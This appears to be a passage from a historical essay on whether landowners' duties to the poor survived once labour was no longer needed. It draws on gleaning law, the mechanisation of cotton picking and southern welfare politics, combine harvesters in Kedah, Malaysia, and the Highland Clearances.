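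Another difficulty with Polanyi's theory is that particular groups, not society as a whole, pass laws, usually to protect themselves. Polanyi counted tariffs on corn among the measures that protected land from the market, yet the Corn Law of 1815 made bread more expensive for the labourers who, under the same theory, needed protection. Because protecting one group could raise prices for another, the theory is of little help in predicting who will be protected, or when.

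Some working people defended themselves as consumers by setting up co-operative flour mills. The Union Mill, founded in Birmingham in 1796, had 1,360 subscribers, most of them labouring men, and supplied them with bread at cost. Thompson regards the early co-operative mills as heirs of the moral economy, though their members ran the mills themselves instead of asking a magistrate to tell the miller what was fair.

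### Carlyle and the cash nexus

Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish essayist, complained in *Chartism* (1839) that cash payment had become the only "nexus", or bond, between one person and another. He meant that employers believed they owed their workers only wages. In *Past and Present* (1843) he imagined a mill-owner who asks what his workers' starvation has to do with him, since he hired them fairly in the market and paid them to the last sixpence.

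Carlyle's best example is a poor Irish widow in Edinburgh who went from one charity to another with her three children. Each turned her away. She caught typhus and died, and the fever she spread killed seventeen other people in her lane. Carlyle wrote that her neighbours had denied she was their sister, but she proved it by killing them. He is arguing partly from self-interest, since it would have been cheaper to help her. But the charities gained nothing from her labour and had no reason to fear a riot, so self-interest would have led them to help her only if they had foreseen the outbreak.

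Carlyle wanted to restore the old bond between master and worker, including the master's authority as well as his care. He admired a serf in Walter Scott's *Ivanhoe* who wore a brass collar but could count on food and lodging, and he wanted employers to become "Captains of Industry" whose workers stayed for life. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels took up his phrase about cash payment in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848) but did not want to restore that bond. Many workers did not want it back either, and cash wages at least let them leave a bad master.

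Carlyle's complaint fits the factory better than the food market, because even under the old rules the weaver who bought a bushel of wheat was usually a stranger to the farmer who sold it, and cash was already the main thing that passed between them. The rules had limited how far the farmer could profit from the buyer's need for bread. Without them, a seller could treat a shortage as an opportunity. In 1802 a farmer and corn merchant at Whittlesford in Cambridgeshire noted in his diary that he had sold rye to the poor at 2s 6d a peck, with the parish paying him another 1s 9d. He had bought the rye for less than half its new selling price and made a profit of more than £1,000. He wrote, "It was a Blessing to the Poor and good to me."

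### Gleaning after 1788

Gleaning was an old claim to food that survived even though a court had rejected it. After the harvest, women and children gathered the ears of corn that the reapers had left in the fields. In 1788 the Court of Common Pleas decided *Steel v Houghton*, a case that a Suffolk landowner had brought against a labouring family for gleaning on his land. The historian Peter King (2009), in *Legal change, customary right and social conflict in late eighteenth-century England*, quotes the judgment that "no person has, at common law, a right to glean in the harvest field". One of the four judges disagreed, and cited the Bible. The others thought that such a right was inconsistent with private property, and that the poor could not turn a farmer's charity into a legal claim. Burke drew much the same distinction between commerce and mercy a few years later.

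Legal handbooks treated the judgment as settled law for more than a century, but villagers mostly ignored it. King (2009), in *Gleaners, farmers and the failure of legal sanctions in England 1750–1850*, uses the conflicts that followed to question how easily property owners could use the courts against the poor, and to challenge the idea that such customs simply became crimes.

Gleaning on a farmer's stubble was normally a trespass, so he could sue, but a lawsuit cost far more than the corn was worth and the gleaner seldom had any money to pay damages. If he drove the women off by force, they could charge him with assault. They also came in groups and knew each other, which made them hard to intimidate. In many parishes a bell signalled when gleaners could start and stop, much as a bell had once opened the corn market to the poor.

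Gleaning was easier to keep than the market rules because it did not depend on officials to enforce it or dealers to obey it. The leftover corn lay in a field that everybody in the village could see. The farmer lost little by letting people take it, and refusing meant offending the families of men he needed for the harvest. He also paid poor rates, so it was in his interest for them to have some flour for the winter. Each of the accounts of the old duties could explain why he allowed gleaning, so its survival does not prove that he believed in it.

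The judgment of 1788 applied to farmers in every district, so it cannot explain why they behaved differently from one district to another. In the old corn-growing lowlands, farmers had long regarded the ears of corn left scattered after the harvest as belonging to the poor. Many of these farmers worked small holdings and had relatives among the labourers. On the uplands, where large-scale corn growing began only in the later eighteenth century, farms were bigger and the custom was weak.

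Upland farmers left less for the gleaners by changing from the sickle to the scythe, which did not require winning a lawsuit. The sickle left a long stubble that could not be raked properly, so the fallen ears stayed in it. The scythe left a shorter stubble, which farmers could rake to keep most of the loose corn. High grain prices during the wars made this more worthwhile. Some agricultural writers mentioned the loss to the poor, but most upland farmers did not think it a good reason to keep the sickle.

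Upland farmers also complained that gleaning took away workers. Mowing needed extra people to gather the corn behind the scythes, and a woman gleaning for her own family was not available to do it for wages. The farmers wanted to end the custom because they needed the labour of the poor.

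## When machines replaced the labour of the poor

The upland farmers who stopped women from gleaning still wanted to hire them. In the twentieth century, however, cotton planters in the American South and rice farmers in northern Malaysia adopted harvesting machines and soon no longer needed most of the people who had brought in the crop by hand. They had given these workers benefits beyond their wages. If those benefits were payment for labour, we would expect them to end when the labour did, whatever the planters and farmers thought they owed.

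### What a cotton planter's protection was worth

The planters Alston and Ferrie describe gave loyal workers housing, credit, medical care and help with the law. In a review of their book *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, the economist William J. Collins adds recreation. Help with the law mattered most to Black workers, because Jim Crow laws segregated them, most of them could not vote, and white people who attacked them seldom faced punishment.

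Planters relied on their political representatives to keep things this way, as Alston and Ferrie note in the *Conclusion* to the book. Southern politicians also gave Black children poor schools. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove 2008) follows the historian Gavin Wright in treating this as a deliberate way to stop people from leaving for better-paid work. In 1950 the median adult had 7.6 years of schooling in Louisiana and South Carolina, compared with 11.6 in California. These figures include white adults, whose schools were better.

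Even federal help came through local white men. Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* reports that Black farmers commonly voted in referendums on cotton quotas, because the federal farm programme needed a majority of all farmers to approve the quotas. But they could seldom vote for the committeemen who ran the programme in their county.

### The mechanical picker

Inventors had tried for a century to build a machine that could pick cotton. In April 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of one that worked. Its wet, barbed spindles turned inside the plant and pulled the cotton out of its bur. The machine was expensive, so it paid best on large, flat farms with heavy crops. A 1947 company study estimated the total market at 7,113 machines, but by 1963 the firm had sold more than 24,000.

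The table lists Heinicke and Grove's dates for the spread of the picker alongside the costs they calculated in *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke 2003). The costs are in cents per pound of cotton at 1960 prices.

| Region | Machines passed 10% of the harvest | Years from 10% to 90% | Cost in 1949, machine / hand | Cost in 1964, machine / hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (California, Arizona, New Mexico) | 1951 | 11 | 6.9 / 13.1 | 3.3 / 10.5 |
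| Delta states (Mississippi, Arkansas, Louisiana, Missouri) | 1953 | 14 | 9.4 / 11.8 | 5.6 / 7.7 |
| Southeast (from Alabama to the Carolinas) | 1960 | 9 | 11.1 / 10.7 | 8.0 / 8.5 |

In the country as a whole, machines passed 10 per cent of the harvest in 1951 and 90 per cent about sixteen years later.

A planter who bought a mechanical cotton picker could not send his tenants away at once, because until the late 1950s cotton still had to be thinned and weeded by hand with hoes, especially in the humid South, where weeds grew fast. If he evicted a family after the harvest, he would be short of workers in the spring. Weedkillers removed this difficulty, and Heinicke and Grove found that most of the displacement came after 1959. A tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, remembered the machines arriving around 1950 and increasing every year. At first people still picked the ends of the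 rows, but later most picked nothing.

Some planters held back from mechanizing. A government study of plantations in the Mississippi Delta in the 1950s found owners who replaced workers with machines only as the workers left. Lee Wilson and Company, which owned 50,000 acres in Arkansas, did not start machine harvesting until the late 1950s, although another large plantation had been picking its whole crop with experimental machines since 1944.

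Heinicke and Grove looked for signs that such loyalty had slowed the machine across the region, and found little. The Delta states and the Southeast had much the same customs, yet the Southeast reached 10 per cent mechanisation seven years after the Delta, while the Delta was only two years behind the West. At 20 per cent, however, both gaps were about four years. Costs explain the pattern better. Growers in the Southeast had little reason to buy the machine until it was about as cheap as hand picking, and then they changed faster than anyone else. The test is indirect, because they compared whole states and used schooling as a stand-in for custom. A few hundred considerate planters could have kept their tenants for years without affecting the figures. If there were many more, they didn't delay the change for long.

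### Pushed out or drawn away

Alston and Ferrie's explanation depends on planters no longer needing workers, but many workers may have left before then. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that farm labourers in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi moved away for better opportunities and that the picker let growers carry on without them. Jerome (2020), in *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe*, describes planters in the Mississippi Delta who turned to machines during and after the Second World War because the departure of Black workers had made labour expensive. In the early 1950s, one Delta planter after another also told visiting investigators that machines had not displaced a single person on his land. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, remembered the arrival of the pickers differently: "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

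Picking wages are the best evidence on this question. If workers had been leaving faster than machines could replace them, growers would have had to pay the remaining pickers more. Grove and Heinicke found that real pay for picking fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, while the price of cotton fell by 16 per cent.

They then estimated how much each cause contributed, using yearly figures for twelve cotton states. In one version of the estimate, each fall of 1 per cent in the cost of machine picking reduced the amount of cotton picked by hand by 1.29 per cent. Machine costs fell by an average of 4.04 per cent a year, so they account for

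1.29 × 4.04 ≈ 5.2 per cent a year.

Hand picking fell by 9.3 per cent a year, a rate that would leave less than a quarter of it after fifteen years. Cheaper machines explain 5.2 percentage points of that annual fall, or 56 per cent of the decline. The share rose to 65 per cent when Grove and Heinicke allowed for whatever else was happening in each year, and was 47 per cent when they estimated growers' demand for pickers separately from the supply of people willing to pick.

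In a fourth version, machines explain only 10 per cent of the decline and higher wages outside farming explain 26 per cent. This version assumes that a heavier crop made more people want to pick cotton but did not make growers want more pickers. Grove and Heinicke were right to reject this assumption, since a grower with twice as much cotton in the field needs more people to pick it.

The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev had earlier attributed 79 per cent of the decline to higher wages elsewhere and 21 per cent to machines. They compared only these two causes. Their figures began in 1930, eighteen years before a grower could buy a picker from International Harvester, and so included the war years, when factories and the army did draw people away from the cotton fields.

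Grove and Heinicke probably underestimated the attraction of other jobs after 1949. In the version of their analysis that gives 56 per cent, higher factory wages appear to increase hand picking slightly, which makes little sense. California had both high factory wages and heavy cotton crops, and the method cannot fully separate their effects. Wright's account seems the most plausible. Better jobs drew people away in the 1940s, which encouraged planters to look for machines, and in the 1950s the machines pushed out many of those who remained.

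The best test of the planters' promises is what happened to the families who stayed longest. People who left for Chicago in 1943 had found something they preferred to a planter's protection, while those still on the land after 1959 probably included many who had relied on it most. The harvest figures do not show where these later families went. Some may have moved only as far as the nearest town, and the old cotton belt still had some of the poorest rural districts in the country at the start of this century.

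### Federal money for growing less cotton

The federal government also reduced the work by paying growers to plant grass instead of cotton under the Soil Bank, which operated from 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964. In 1958 growers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, 29 per cent of the land they had planted two years before. Growers in Georgia planted only 43 per cent of the cotton acreage the government allowed them, while those in Arizona, where land was better, planted 96 per cent.

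In those four years hand picking fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual. Grove and Heinicke could not measure the Soil Bank programme directly in each state, so they treated any unusual fall in those years as its effect. The 1957–58 recession might have been responsible instead, but they found no similar fall in 1961, when unemployment was almost as high. The Soil Bank is therefore the most likely cause.

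The payments went to the grower, and the labourers who had lost their work received nothing from the scheme. Congress had also paid for much of the research that adapted cotton plants, gins and farming methods to the new machine, but petitions to retrain displaced farm workers or help them move failed.

Farm policy also reduced planters' need for workers, so it largely fits Alston and Ferrie's explanation. But it complicates their treatment of the mechanical picker as an outside shock that ended a bargain between planter and worker, because the government sped up the change. With a powerful lobby in Washington, growers had some influence over the programmes that made their workers unnecessary.

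### What planters stopped giving

The most visible loss was housing. Thousands of sharecroppers' cabins had stood along the fields and roads, and the historian Gilbert Fite thought their demolition changed the southern landscape more than anything else. A family that lost its cabin usually lost its garden plot and credit too. Alston and Ferrie argue that planters who no longer gained from looking after workers were content to leave that cost to the public.

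There is little evidence of which paternalist obligations individual planters dropped, or when, so Alston and Ferrie rely on votes in Congress. In 1943 southern planters and their representatives cut back the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor tenants and tried to get them better contracts. In 1964 committees dominated by southerners sent two large welfare measures to the floor, the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, which was the core of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Alston and Ferrie conclude that mechanisation had removed the planters' reason to oppose such programmes.

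*Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s* (Ballantyne, 2023) shows that this acceptance came with conditions. Each state and county decided whether to offer food stamps and who qualified. Families had to buy the stamps, which were worth more than they cost, so a household without cash got nothing. A county could not offer both stamps and free surplus food, and whenever a county switched to stamps, fewer people received help.

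Local control let officials pressure people to leave. Black residents were close to winning power in plantation counties, where their growing number of voters worried planters, and profitable farming no longer depended on their labour. Ballantyne reports that many southern politicians accepted federal welfare on terms that helped drive Black labourers out of the region by denying them jobs and food. Alston and Ferrie also note that most of the new benefits went to northern cities, which gave people another reason to go. If protection is payment for labour, we would expect planters to stop helping workers they no longer need. Here some of the powerful also stood to gain from those workers' hunger, because people who moved north could no longer vote in the South.

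### Machines, votes and cheap labour

Kousser objected, in his review for the Independent Institute, that Congress brought farm workers into Social Security in 1950, 1954 and 1956, when machines still picked little of the South's cotton. Few people in 1950 seem to have expected planters to stop needing pickers so soon, which makes it less likely that southern politicians saw the change coming. Government experts thought that machines might pick 10 per cent of the Arkansas crop in 1955, but machines picked 25 per cent.

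Planters may have had other reasons to give way that did not depend on the mechanical cotton picker. Grove and Heinicke note that tenancy had already shrunk drastically in much of the cotton belt by 1956, so there were fewer tenants whose loyalty a federal pension could weaken. A planter with elderly tenants might also have been glad to have someone else support them.

Kousser's main alternative explanation was political. Nearly 40 per cent of Black adults in the South had already registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and cities and suburbs were growing, so senators who had once listened mainly to planters now had other voters to please. Kousser wanted direct evidence from the papers of members of Congress before he would accept that machines were the main cause.

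Ballantyne supplies some evidence for the political explanation. Ernest Hollings, a senator from South Carolina, quietly met Black ministers during his 1968 campaign to seek their support, while voting against civil rights measures. After he won, he toured poor districts with reporters and called for much more spending on food. In September 1969 the Senate voted 54 to 40 to replace a food stamp bill with a more generous one. Eight of the 24 southern senators, counting Kentucky's, voted for the change, seven of them from outside the Deep South. By then machines picked almost all the cotton, so mechanisation cannot explain why senators from Tennessee voted differently from senators from Alabama. Ballantyne thinks racial politics explains the difference, because senators from states with smaller Black populations found it easier to support food aid.

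Machines may still have made these votes possible. Grove and Heinicke suggest that once planters no longer wanted a captive workforce, southern politicians also had less reason to block civil rights laws. But civil rights organisers and marchers forced politicians to act too. The largest displacement of pickers, the civil rights laws and the first food stamp law all came within about eight years, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

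Southern senators were much less divided over cash. President Nixon proposed a guaranteed income, starting at $1,600 a year for a family of four. In October 1972 the Senate shelved a more generous version by 52 votes to 34. Nineteen of the 22 senators from the former Confederate states voted to shelve it, and the other three did not vote. Lester Maddox, the governor of Georgia, had warned that nobody would be willing to work as a maid, janitor or housekeeper. Russell Long of Louisiana said that people in Mississippi would rather go fishing than work in a cotton gin or a shoe factory.

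Southern employers still needed poor people, but as cleaners and factory hands instead of cotton pickers. Food stamps did less than cash to free these workers from bad jobs, since workers couldn't pay rent with them. This supports Alston and Ferrie's view that employers resist public help that makes workers more independent. It also supports Kousser's simpler explanation that employers wanted cheap labour, because a shoe factory owner who had never paid a worker's medical bills could still oppose a guaranteed income.

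Some of the planter's old power passed to the welfare office. A report on South Carolina in 1972 found that officials who checked a sharecropper's income believed his employer rather than him. Congress had already begun to take decisions away from local people. Amendments of 1971 set national rules on who qualified for food stamps, which doubled the monthly income a South Carolina family of four could earn and still get them, from $180 to $360. A law of 1973 required every county to run the programme by the middle of 1974, and in 1977 Congress stopped making people pay for the stamps.

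### Combine harvesters in Sedaka

Popkin had attacked James Scott's account of what peasants expected from landlords. In 1978 Scott went to live in a village of about seventy households in the main rice-growing district of Kedah, in north-west Malaysia. In *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott (1985) calls the village Sedaka to protect the people who talked to him.

A government irrigation scheme had allowed farmers there to grow two rice crops a year from 1972. At first this was good for labourers, who had twice as much planting and reaping to do. In 1976, businessmen from outside the village began hiring out combine harvesters, and by 1980 the machines were cutting about four-fifths of the district's rice. Scott estimates that they eliminated two-thirds of the paid work available to smallholders and landless people. The cotton picker had taken more than a decade to have a similar effect in the Delta.

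The loss fell hardest on families who farmed little or no land, because they depended on harvest wages for much of their cash. They also lost most of their gleanings. Hand threshing left some rice on the stalks, which poor women and children could beat out and keep, but the combine left very little. A household with a good-sized farm lost some wages but saved time and trouble on its own harvest.

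Land rental terms changed too. Many tenants had paid their rent after the harvest, and could ask the landlord to accept less if the crop was poor. More and more landlords now wanted a fixed sum in cash before the season began, so tenants had to find the money before they had grown anything and bore the whole loss if the crop failed. Machines also made it easier for owners to farm the land themselves, or to lease it to richer people who could work large areas with little labour.

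Scott could check this change against a 1968 study of land tenure in the village, because the Japanese researcher who did it, Kenzo Horii, gave him the results. The evidence on gifts and feasts is weaker. Scott arrived two years after the combines, so he had to rely on villagers' memories, and he found that rich and poor disagreed about the past. According to his account, farmers had often given their harvest workers rice on top of their wages and counted it as part of the alms that Islam requires. These gifts largely stopped when farmers stopped hiring reapers. Wealthier families also held fewer of the feasts to which they had invited their poorer neighbours.

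Gifts that went mainly to harvest workers, and stopped when machines replaced them, look like payment for labour. The giver may have sincerely thought of the gifts as charity, but he gave them to people whose work he wanted, and he did not seek out other poor people to help when he no longer needed that work.

### The boycott

The combines could not plant rice, so farmers still hired groups of women to do it by hand, and the women could withhold this labour. Some of the groups tried to avoid planting for farmers who had hired a combine for the harvest. Without announcing a strike, they let the farmers know indirectly that they were unhappy and put off the work.

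The farmers answered that they would bring in labourers from elsewhere, and some began to do so. The women gave in because they had already lost the harvest wages and could not afford to lose the planting wages too. A public strike would probably have ended the same way, but the hints let both sides pretend afterwards that they had not quarrelled. This mattered to women who would have to ask the same farmers for work the next season.

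In other parts of the district people put sand in the fuel tanks of combines and blocked their way with felled trees, but this did not stop the machines. English labourers had more success against threshing machines in 1830, when thousands of them rose up together. In Kedah the attacks were scattered and anonymous, and the owners of the combines lived elsewhere.

Scott argues more broadly that most poor people, for most of history, have found open protest too dangerous. Instead, they have worked slowly, stolen small amounts, pretended not to understand orders and spread stories about the people who mistreated them. He thinks this kind of resistance is often the most effective in the long run, because thousands of small refusals can wreck a policy. It may have protected people in Sedaka from worse treatment, but it did not bring back the harvest work. Slow work hurts an employer only while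 he needs the worker, so the combine weakened this kind of resistance as well as open protest.

### Who counted as poor

Rich and poor villagers alike said that a man with plenty should help neighbours who had too little, and that a man who could work should do so. According to Scott, they argued about the facts: who was rich and who was poor, how rich and how poor, whether a particular man was stingy, and whether another avoided work.

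Richer farmers and the poor disagreed about who was rich and who deserved help, which decided who had to give. The farmers said they were only getting by, described poor neighbours as lazy or better off than they claimed, and said they had turned to machines because reapers were slow or hard to find. The poor called the same farmers wealthy, proud and mean, and said plenty of people had been ready to work. A farmer could therefore agree that he had a duty to the poor and still give nothing, because in his view he was not rich and the man asking for help did not deserve it.

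Scott's finding weakens the idea that shared norms are enough to protect people. The farmers' beliefs about charity seem to have changed less than their behaviour. The poor could still use the norm to shame a farmer behind his back, and gossip worried people who cared about their standing in the village. The rich also insisted that they were not rich, which they would have had little reason to do if they had felt no obligation at all.

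The villagers may only have said what a visiting professor, or their neighbours, wanted to hear. Scott noticed that poor villagers were polite to the rich in public and criticised them in private, and he could not be certain what the rich said when he was not there. He worked from notes, and the village was small. In his last two months he asked most of the villagers what they thought of his conclusions, and he changed the book in response. There is therefore better evidence that everyone appealed to the same values than that everyone believed in them.

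### Who replaced the patron

In both places, the benefits tied to the harvest, such as a tenant's cabin or a reaper's gift of rice, mostly ended when the work did. Alston and Ferrie's explanation fits these benefits well. What survived depended partly on where people lived afterwards. The rich and poor of Sedaka were still neighbours, and the poor went on judging the rich by the old standards. Many southern tenants had left for distant cities, where their opinion of a planter could not hurt him.

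The old standards had also differed. Villagers in Sedaka accused the rich of breaking rules that the rich themselves accepted. Most white planters had never accepted Black tenants as equals, so tenants who lost a planter's protection had good reason to seek rights from the federal government instead.

Government help in Sedaka was not a right in this sense, because it came through a village committee run by members of the ruling party, UMNO, who tended to be better off than their neighbours. When the government paid for building materials to improve people's houses, the committee gave them to the party's supporters, and poor families who backed the opposition got nothing. Southern welfare offices similarly favoured the employer's word, but they had to follow national rules on who qualified for food stamps. The poor of Sedaka still had to ask their richer neighbours for help, including some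 who had hired the combines.

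## When landlords no longer needed tenants in the Scottish Highlands

Between about 1760 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted or moved the inhabitants of entire districts, a process now known as the Highland Clearances. Unlike in the cotton South, chiefs and the people who farmed their land claimed to be kin, and many of those people believed that this gave them a right to stay. This bond should have been the most likely to hold after labour had lost its value.

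The Gaelic word *dùthchas* joined kinship, inheritance and attachment to a place. Clansmen took it to mean that they could always rent land in the clan's territory, although Scottish law never recognised this right. The meaning seems to have shifted. According to the thesis *Dùthchas*, earlier poets used the word to set out what a leader's people expected of him, and a leader who fell short lost his legitimacy. In the nineteenth century, poets mostly used it for a right that belonged to the tenants themselves, whatever the clan gentry did. People may have stated the right more firmly because landlords were violating it.

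### Fighting men, soldiers and kelp workers

Before 1746, Highland chiefs needed men who would fight for them, because the Crown did not keep order in much of the region. They gave their clansmen land and protection in return for military service and rent, often in goods. After government troops defeated the Jacobite rising at Culloden in 1746, chiefs no longer needed private armies.

Devine (1987) points out that major changes did not begin until about two decades after the defeat, although evictions should have followed quickly if chiefs had protected their clansmen only in return for fighting. He thinks that growing southern demand for Highland goods mattered more than the defeat. Some chiefs had also begun to treat their land as a business much earlier. The Dukes of Argyll auctioned leases in Kintyre from the 1710s, when fighting men were still useful, and across all their lands after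 1737. Clansmen were also tenants, so a chief who no longer needed soldiers could still want their rent until somebody offered more.

The British army gave landlords a new reason to keep men on their estates. *Fatal land*, a thesis on Highland soldiers in America, counts ten Highland battalions sent there between 1756 and 1783. One estimate, probably too high, puts the Highland contribution during the Napoleonic Wars at 74,000 men, from a population of about 300,000. Landlords raised regiments on their estates by promising land in return for service, and Devine notes that after 1800 people on several estates thought this service had earned them secure possession. *Military recruiting in the Scottish Highlands 1739–1815* argues that pressure from tenants during recruitment did much to change how people held land. Appeals to clan loyalty worked less well as the wars went on, and recruiters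 came to depend on cash bounties and on men from the Lowlands and Ireland.

On the west coast and in the islands, landlords also wanted workers for kelp. Labourers cut seaweed, dried it and burned it to make an alkali used in soap and glass. By 1815 the work employed between 25,000 and 30,000 people, according to Devine. Landlords broke up the old jointly held farms and laid out crofts, small individual holdings near the shore. They kept the crofts small so that tenants would have to take other work. One contemporary thought that a crofter needed 200 days of work a year away from his holding to keep his family from destitution.

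### Making emigration dearer

Many tenants preferred to leave. Robert Brown, a sheriff's deputy in Inverness-shire, counted 23 ships that carried 5,391 Highland emigrants to America between 1801 and 1803. Landlords lobbied Parliament to stop the emigration, and in June 1803 it passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which required more space and better food and hygiene on emigrant ships. The encyclopedia article *Passenger Vessels Act 1803* puts the fare to Canada at £3 to £4 before the Act and, in some cases, £10 or more afterwards.

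The humanitarian argument had some basis, because emigrants did travel in bad conditions. Lord Selkirk, who promoted Highland settlement in Canada, accepted that members of the Highland Society had pure motives. But in a chapter reproduced on Electric Scotland as *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*, he accused the Society, which claimed credit for the bill, of recommending measures "inconsistent with every principle of justice". According to Selkirk, in another passage on the same site, the kelp owners reserved the rocks for themselves, paid labourers by the ton, and thought a crowded population useful because it kept wages down.

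Popkin's monopolist patron would have behaved this way. A landlord who valued his tenants as kin might also have wanted them to stay, but he could have offered them larger crofts or lower rents, whereas the Act made it harder for them to leave.

### Sutherland

Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, inherited about half of her county, and with it the descendants of the clan, when she was one year old. Her English husband inherited the Duke of Bridgewater's huge fortune in 1803. Debt drove many other landlords to clear their land, but the Sutherlands were rich when they carried out the largest clearances of all.

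Highland landlords removed their tenants to make way for sheep. Wool prices had risen faster than those of other goods since the 1780s, and sheep farmers could pay much more rent than the existing tenants. A farmer who stocked Cheviots could pay twice as much as one who stocked the hardier Blackface. But Cheviots needed to winter on the low ground where people grew their crops, so a landlord who wanted the higher rent had to move everyone.

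| Year | Place | Removed by the estate |
|---|---|---|
| 1807 | Lairg | about 300 people |
| 1814 | Strathnaver and Brora | 430 families, about 2,000 people |
| 1819 | several districts | 425 families, about 2,000 people |
| 1820 | several districts | 522 families |

If families in 1820 were as large as in 1819, the removals in these four years affected about 6,800 people. Smaller removals took place in between, so the total fits Devine's estimate of 8,000 to 9,000 between about 1810 and 1825 better than the figure of 15,000 that some popular accounts give. The county had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. By the usual rule of one shepherd to 600 sheep, the larger flock needed fewer than 220 shepherds.

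The countess wanted to keep her people. Her managers planned fishing villages, a coal mine at Brora and other industries on the coast, and moved tenants there to work in them. She and her managers were displeased when many of the people from Lairg chose to emigrate. She believed the scheme would benefit the tenants. The historian Eric Richards describes her advisers as "genuinely astonished" when people in the Strath of Kildonan rioted in 1813, driving off the sheep farmers who came to look at the land. After a confrontation of more than six weeks, the estate called in the army, but it also agreed to pay very good prices for the tenants' cattle.

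The next removal damaged the family's reputation. Patrick Sellar, the estate's agent, had successfully bid for the lease of a sheep farm on land he was responsible for clearing. In June 1814 his men burned the house of William Chisholm at Badinloskin, and Chisholm's bedridden mother-in-law died six days later. Accounts differ on whether she was inside when the fire started. A jury acquitted Sellar of culpable homicide in 1816, but the estate soon replaced him.

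James Loch, who took control of the later removals, told his staff to take their time, excuse the arrears of tenants who co-operated, and charge as little as possible for the new crofts. His local agent burned houses anyway in 1819, and *The Observer* reported "the Devastation of Sutherland". The countess asked Loch to find out how her neighbours had behaved. He reported that Lord Moray had sometimes bought the cattle of people he evicted but made no other provision for them, and that Munro of Novar had simply evicted his tenants. Her question suggests that she cared how she compared with other landowners, and by their standards she was generous. The estate's own survey of 1819 found that 68 per cent of the tenants it removed had taken other land on the estate and 2 per cent had emigrated, though it did not follow people who left later.

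The estate stopped objecting to emigration when its people became more expensive to support. Harvests failed inland in 1816 and 1817, and the estate had to feed the destitute. By 1818 the local agent was writing off arrears to encourage tenants to leave. The same family owned the estate throughout, so a change of owner cannot explain the change of policy.

### The end of kelp

In *The Highland Clearances*, Cameron (2015) divides the clearances into two phases. Until 1815 landlords mostly moved people from communal townships to crofts. Afterwards they broke up the crofting communities that had failed and encouraged people to emigrate, especially during the potato famine of 1846 to 1855.

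The price of kelp explains much of the difference. Peace brought back Spanish barilla, a richer source of alkali, the government cut the duties that had protected kelp, and chemists learned to make soda from common salt. A ton of kelp sold at Liverpool for £9 in 1823 and £3 13s 4d in 1828. Cattle prices fell too, and the fisheries stagnated. Meanwhile the population of the crofting districts rose by more than half between 1801 and 1841. Families divided their crofts and lived on potatoes, because an acre of potatoes fed as many people as four acres of oats.

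Devine writes that with the spread of sheep farming the small tenants "rapidly ceased to have much economic value". Most held their land from year to year without a lease, and a landlord needed only a writ from the sheriff court to remove them. Below them were sub-tenants, between a third and a half of the people on some estates, who paid no rent directly to the landlord. Parliament repealed the restrictions on emigrant ships in the 1820s. In 1841 a Commons committee concluded that the crofting parishes had 45,000 to 60,000 too many people. Less than forty years earlier, landowners had asked Parliament to keep people there.

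On Barra, the McNeill chief had built a kelp works and brought in outsiders to run it. When it lost money, he raised the crofters' rents to cover the losses, and he kept the rents high after abandoning the works. He went bankrupt anyway, and his trustees seized most of the islanders' livestock for arrears. Barra passed to Colonel John Gordon of Cluny, one of the richest men in Scotland, who had no ties to the islanders. Gordon let his agent lower the rents to a realistic level, which the islanders' own chief had not done, and tried to start a deep-water fishery, but by 1850 he had owned the island for ten years without any return.

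### Relief in the potato famine

In 1846 blight destroyed potatoes across about three-quarters of the crofting region and put some 200,000 people at risk. Few of them starved, unlike in Ireland. The Highlands had far fewer hungry people, and charities and the government acted sooner.

The government did not trust landlords to act on their own. Sir Charles Trevelyan, the senior official at the Treasury, wrote that September that the people "cannot, under any circumstances, be allowed to starve". He refused to subsidise landlords directly because that would release them from their responsibility to their tenants. Like Portland, he objected to selling food below the market price, so the government's depots charged market rates for meal. But he saw feeding destitute tenants as a duty that came with owning land, and was prepared to enforce it. Relief officers travelled by naval steamer to inspect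 estates, and warned reluctant owners that the government would recover what it spent on their tenants, if necessary by selling part of their land.

Devine's later study of the famine, which uses the relief officers' reports, divides the landlords by what they could afford and what they chose to do. Some had money and spent it on their tenants. Sir James Matheson, who had made a fortune in the Far East and recently bought the island of Lewis, spent £33,000 in three years supporting his. Others, mostly from the old landowning families, had little left to spend. Norman MacLeod of MacLeod, who owned one of the two largest estates on Skye, bought food for his tenants without hesitation, but by the spring of 1847 he had to sell all the property he could and look for work in London, "a ruined man" in his own words. Walter Campbell of Islay also went bankrupt.

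A third group of landlords had the means to pay but would not until the government pressed them. The most notorious was Gordon, who left about £2 million when he died. In the first winter the government had to send grain to his islands, but by the middle of 1847 the senior relief officer thought Gordon had improved. Gordon later said that he had given £1,000 to the relief committee and spent nearly £2,300 more on Barra.

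After the first winter, charities provided most of the famine relief. Arnaud (2022), in *Famine, Relief and Resistance*, describes how the Free Church of Scotland and committees in Edinburgh and Glasgow joined to form the Central Board, which raised £209,376 and ran relief from February 1847 to September 1850. The Board existed because the Scottish poor law gave nothing to people who were fit to work. A man earned a pound and a half of meal for a day's labour on roads or drains, and from 1848 the Board could cut this to a pound. Officials deliberately made the terms harsh to teach Highlanders to be industrious.

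Landlords gained from some of this public help. According to Arnaud, most landlords who took government loans to employ their tenants used the wages to clear rent arrears. From late 1848 the Board offered to pay half the cost of improvements on an estate if the owner took over the relief of its people. A landlord who accepted could be kind to his tenants and improve his property at the same time.

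### From relief to removal

Many landlords who had paid for relief went on to remove people. Devine's *Climax of Clearance* describes clearances larger and more intense than any the Highlands had seen before. The crofting districts lost about a third of their population between the early 1840s and the late 1850s. Landlords paid for nearly 11,000 people to emigrate between 1846 and 1856, and the Highland and Island Emigration Society, which Trevelyan helped to found in 1852, sent another 5,000 to Australia.

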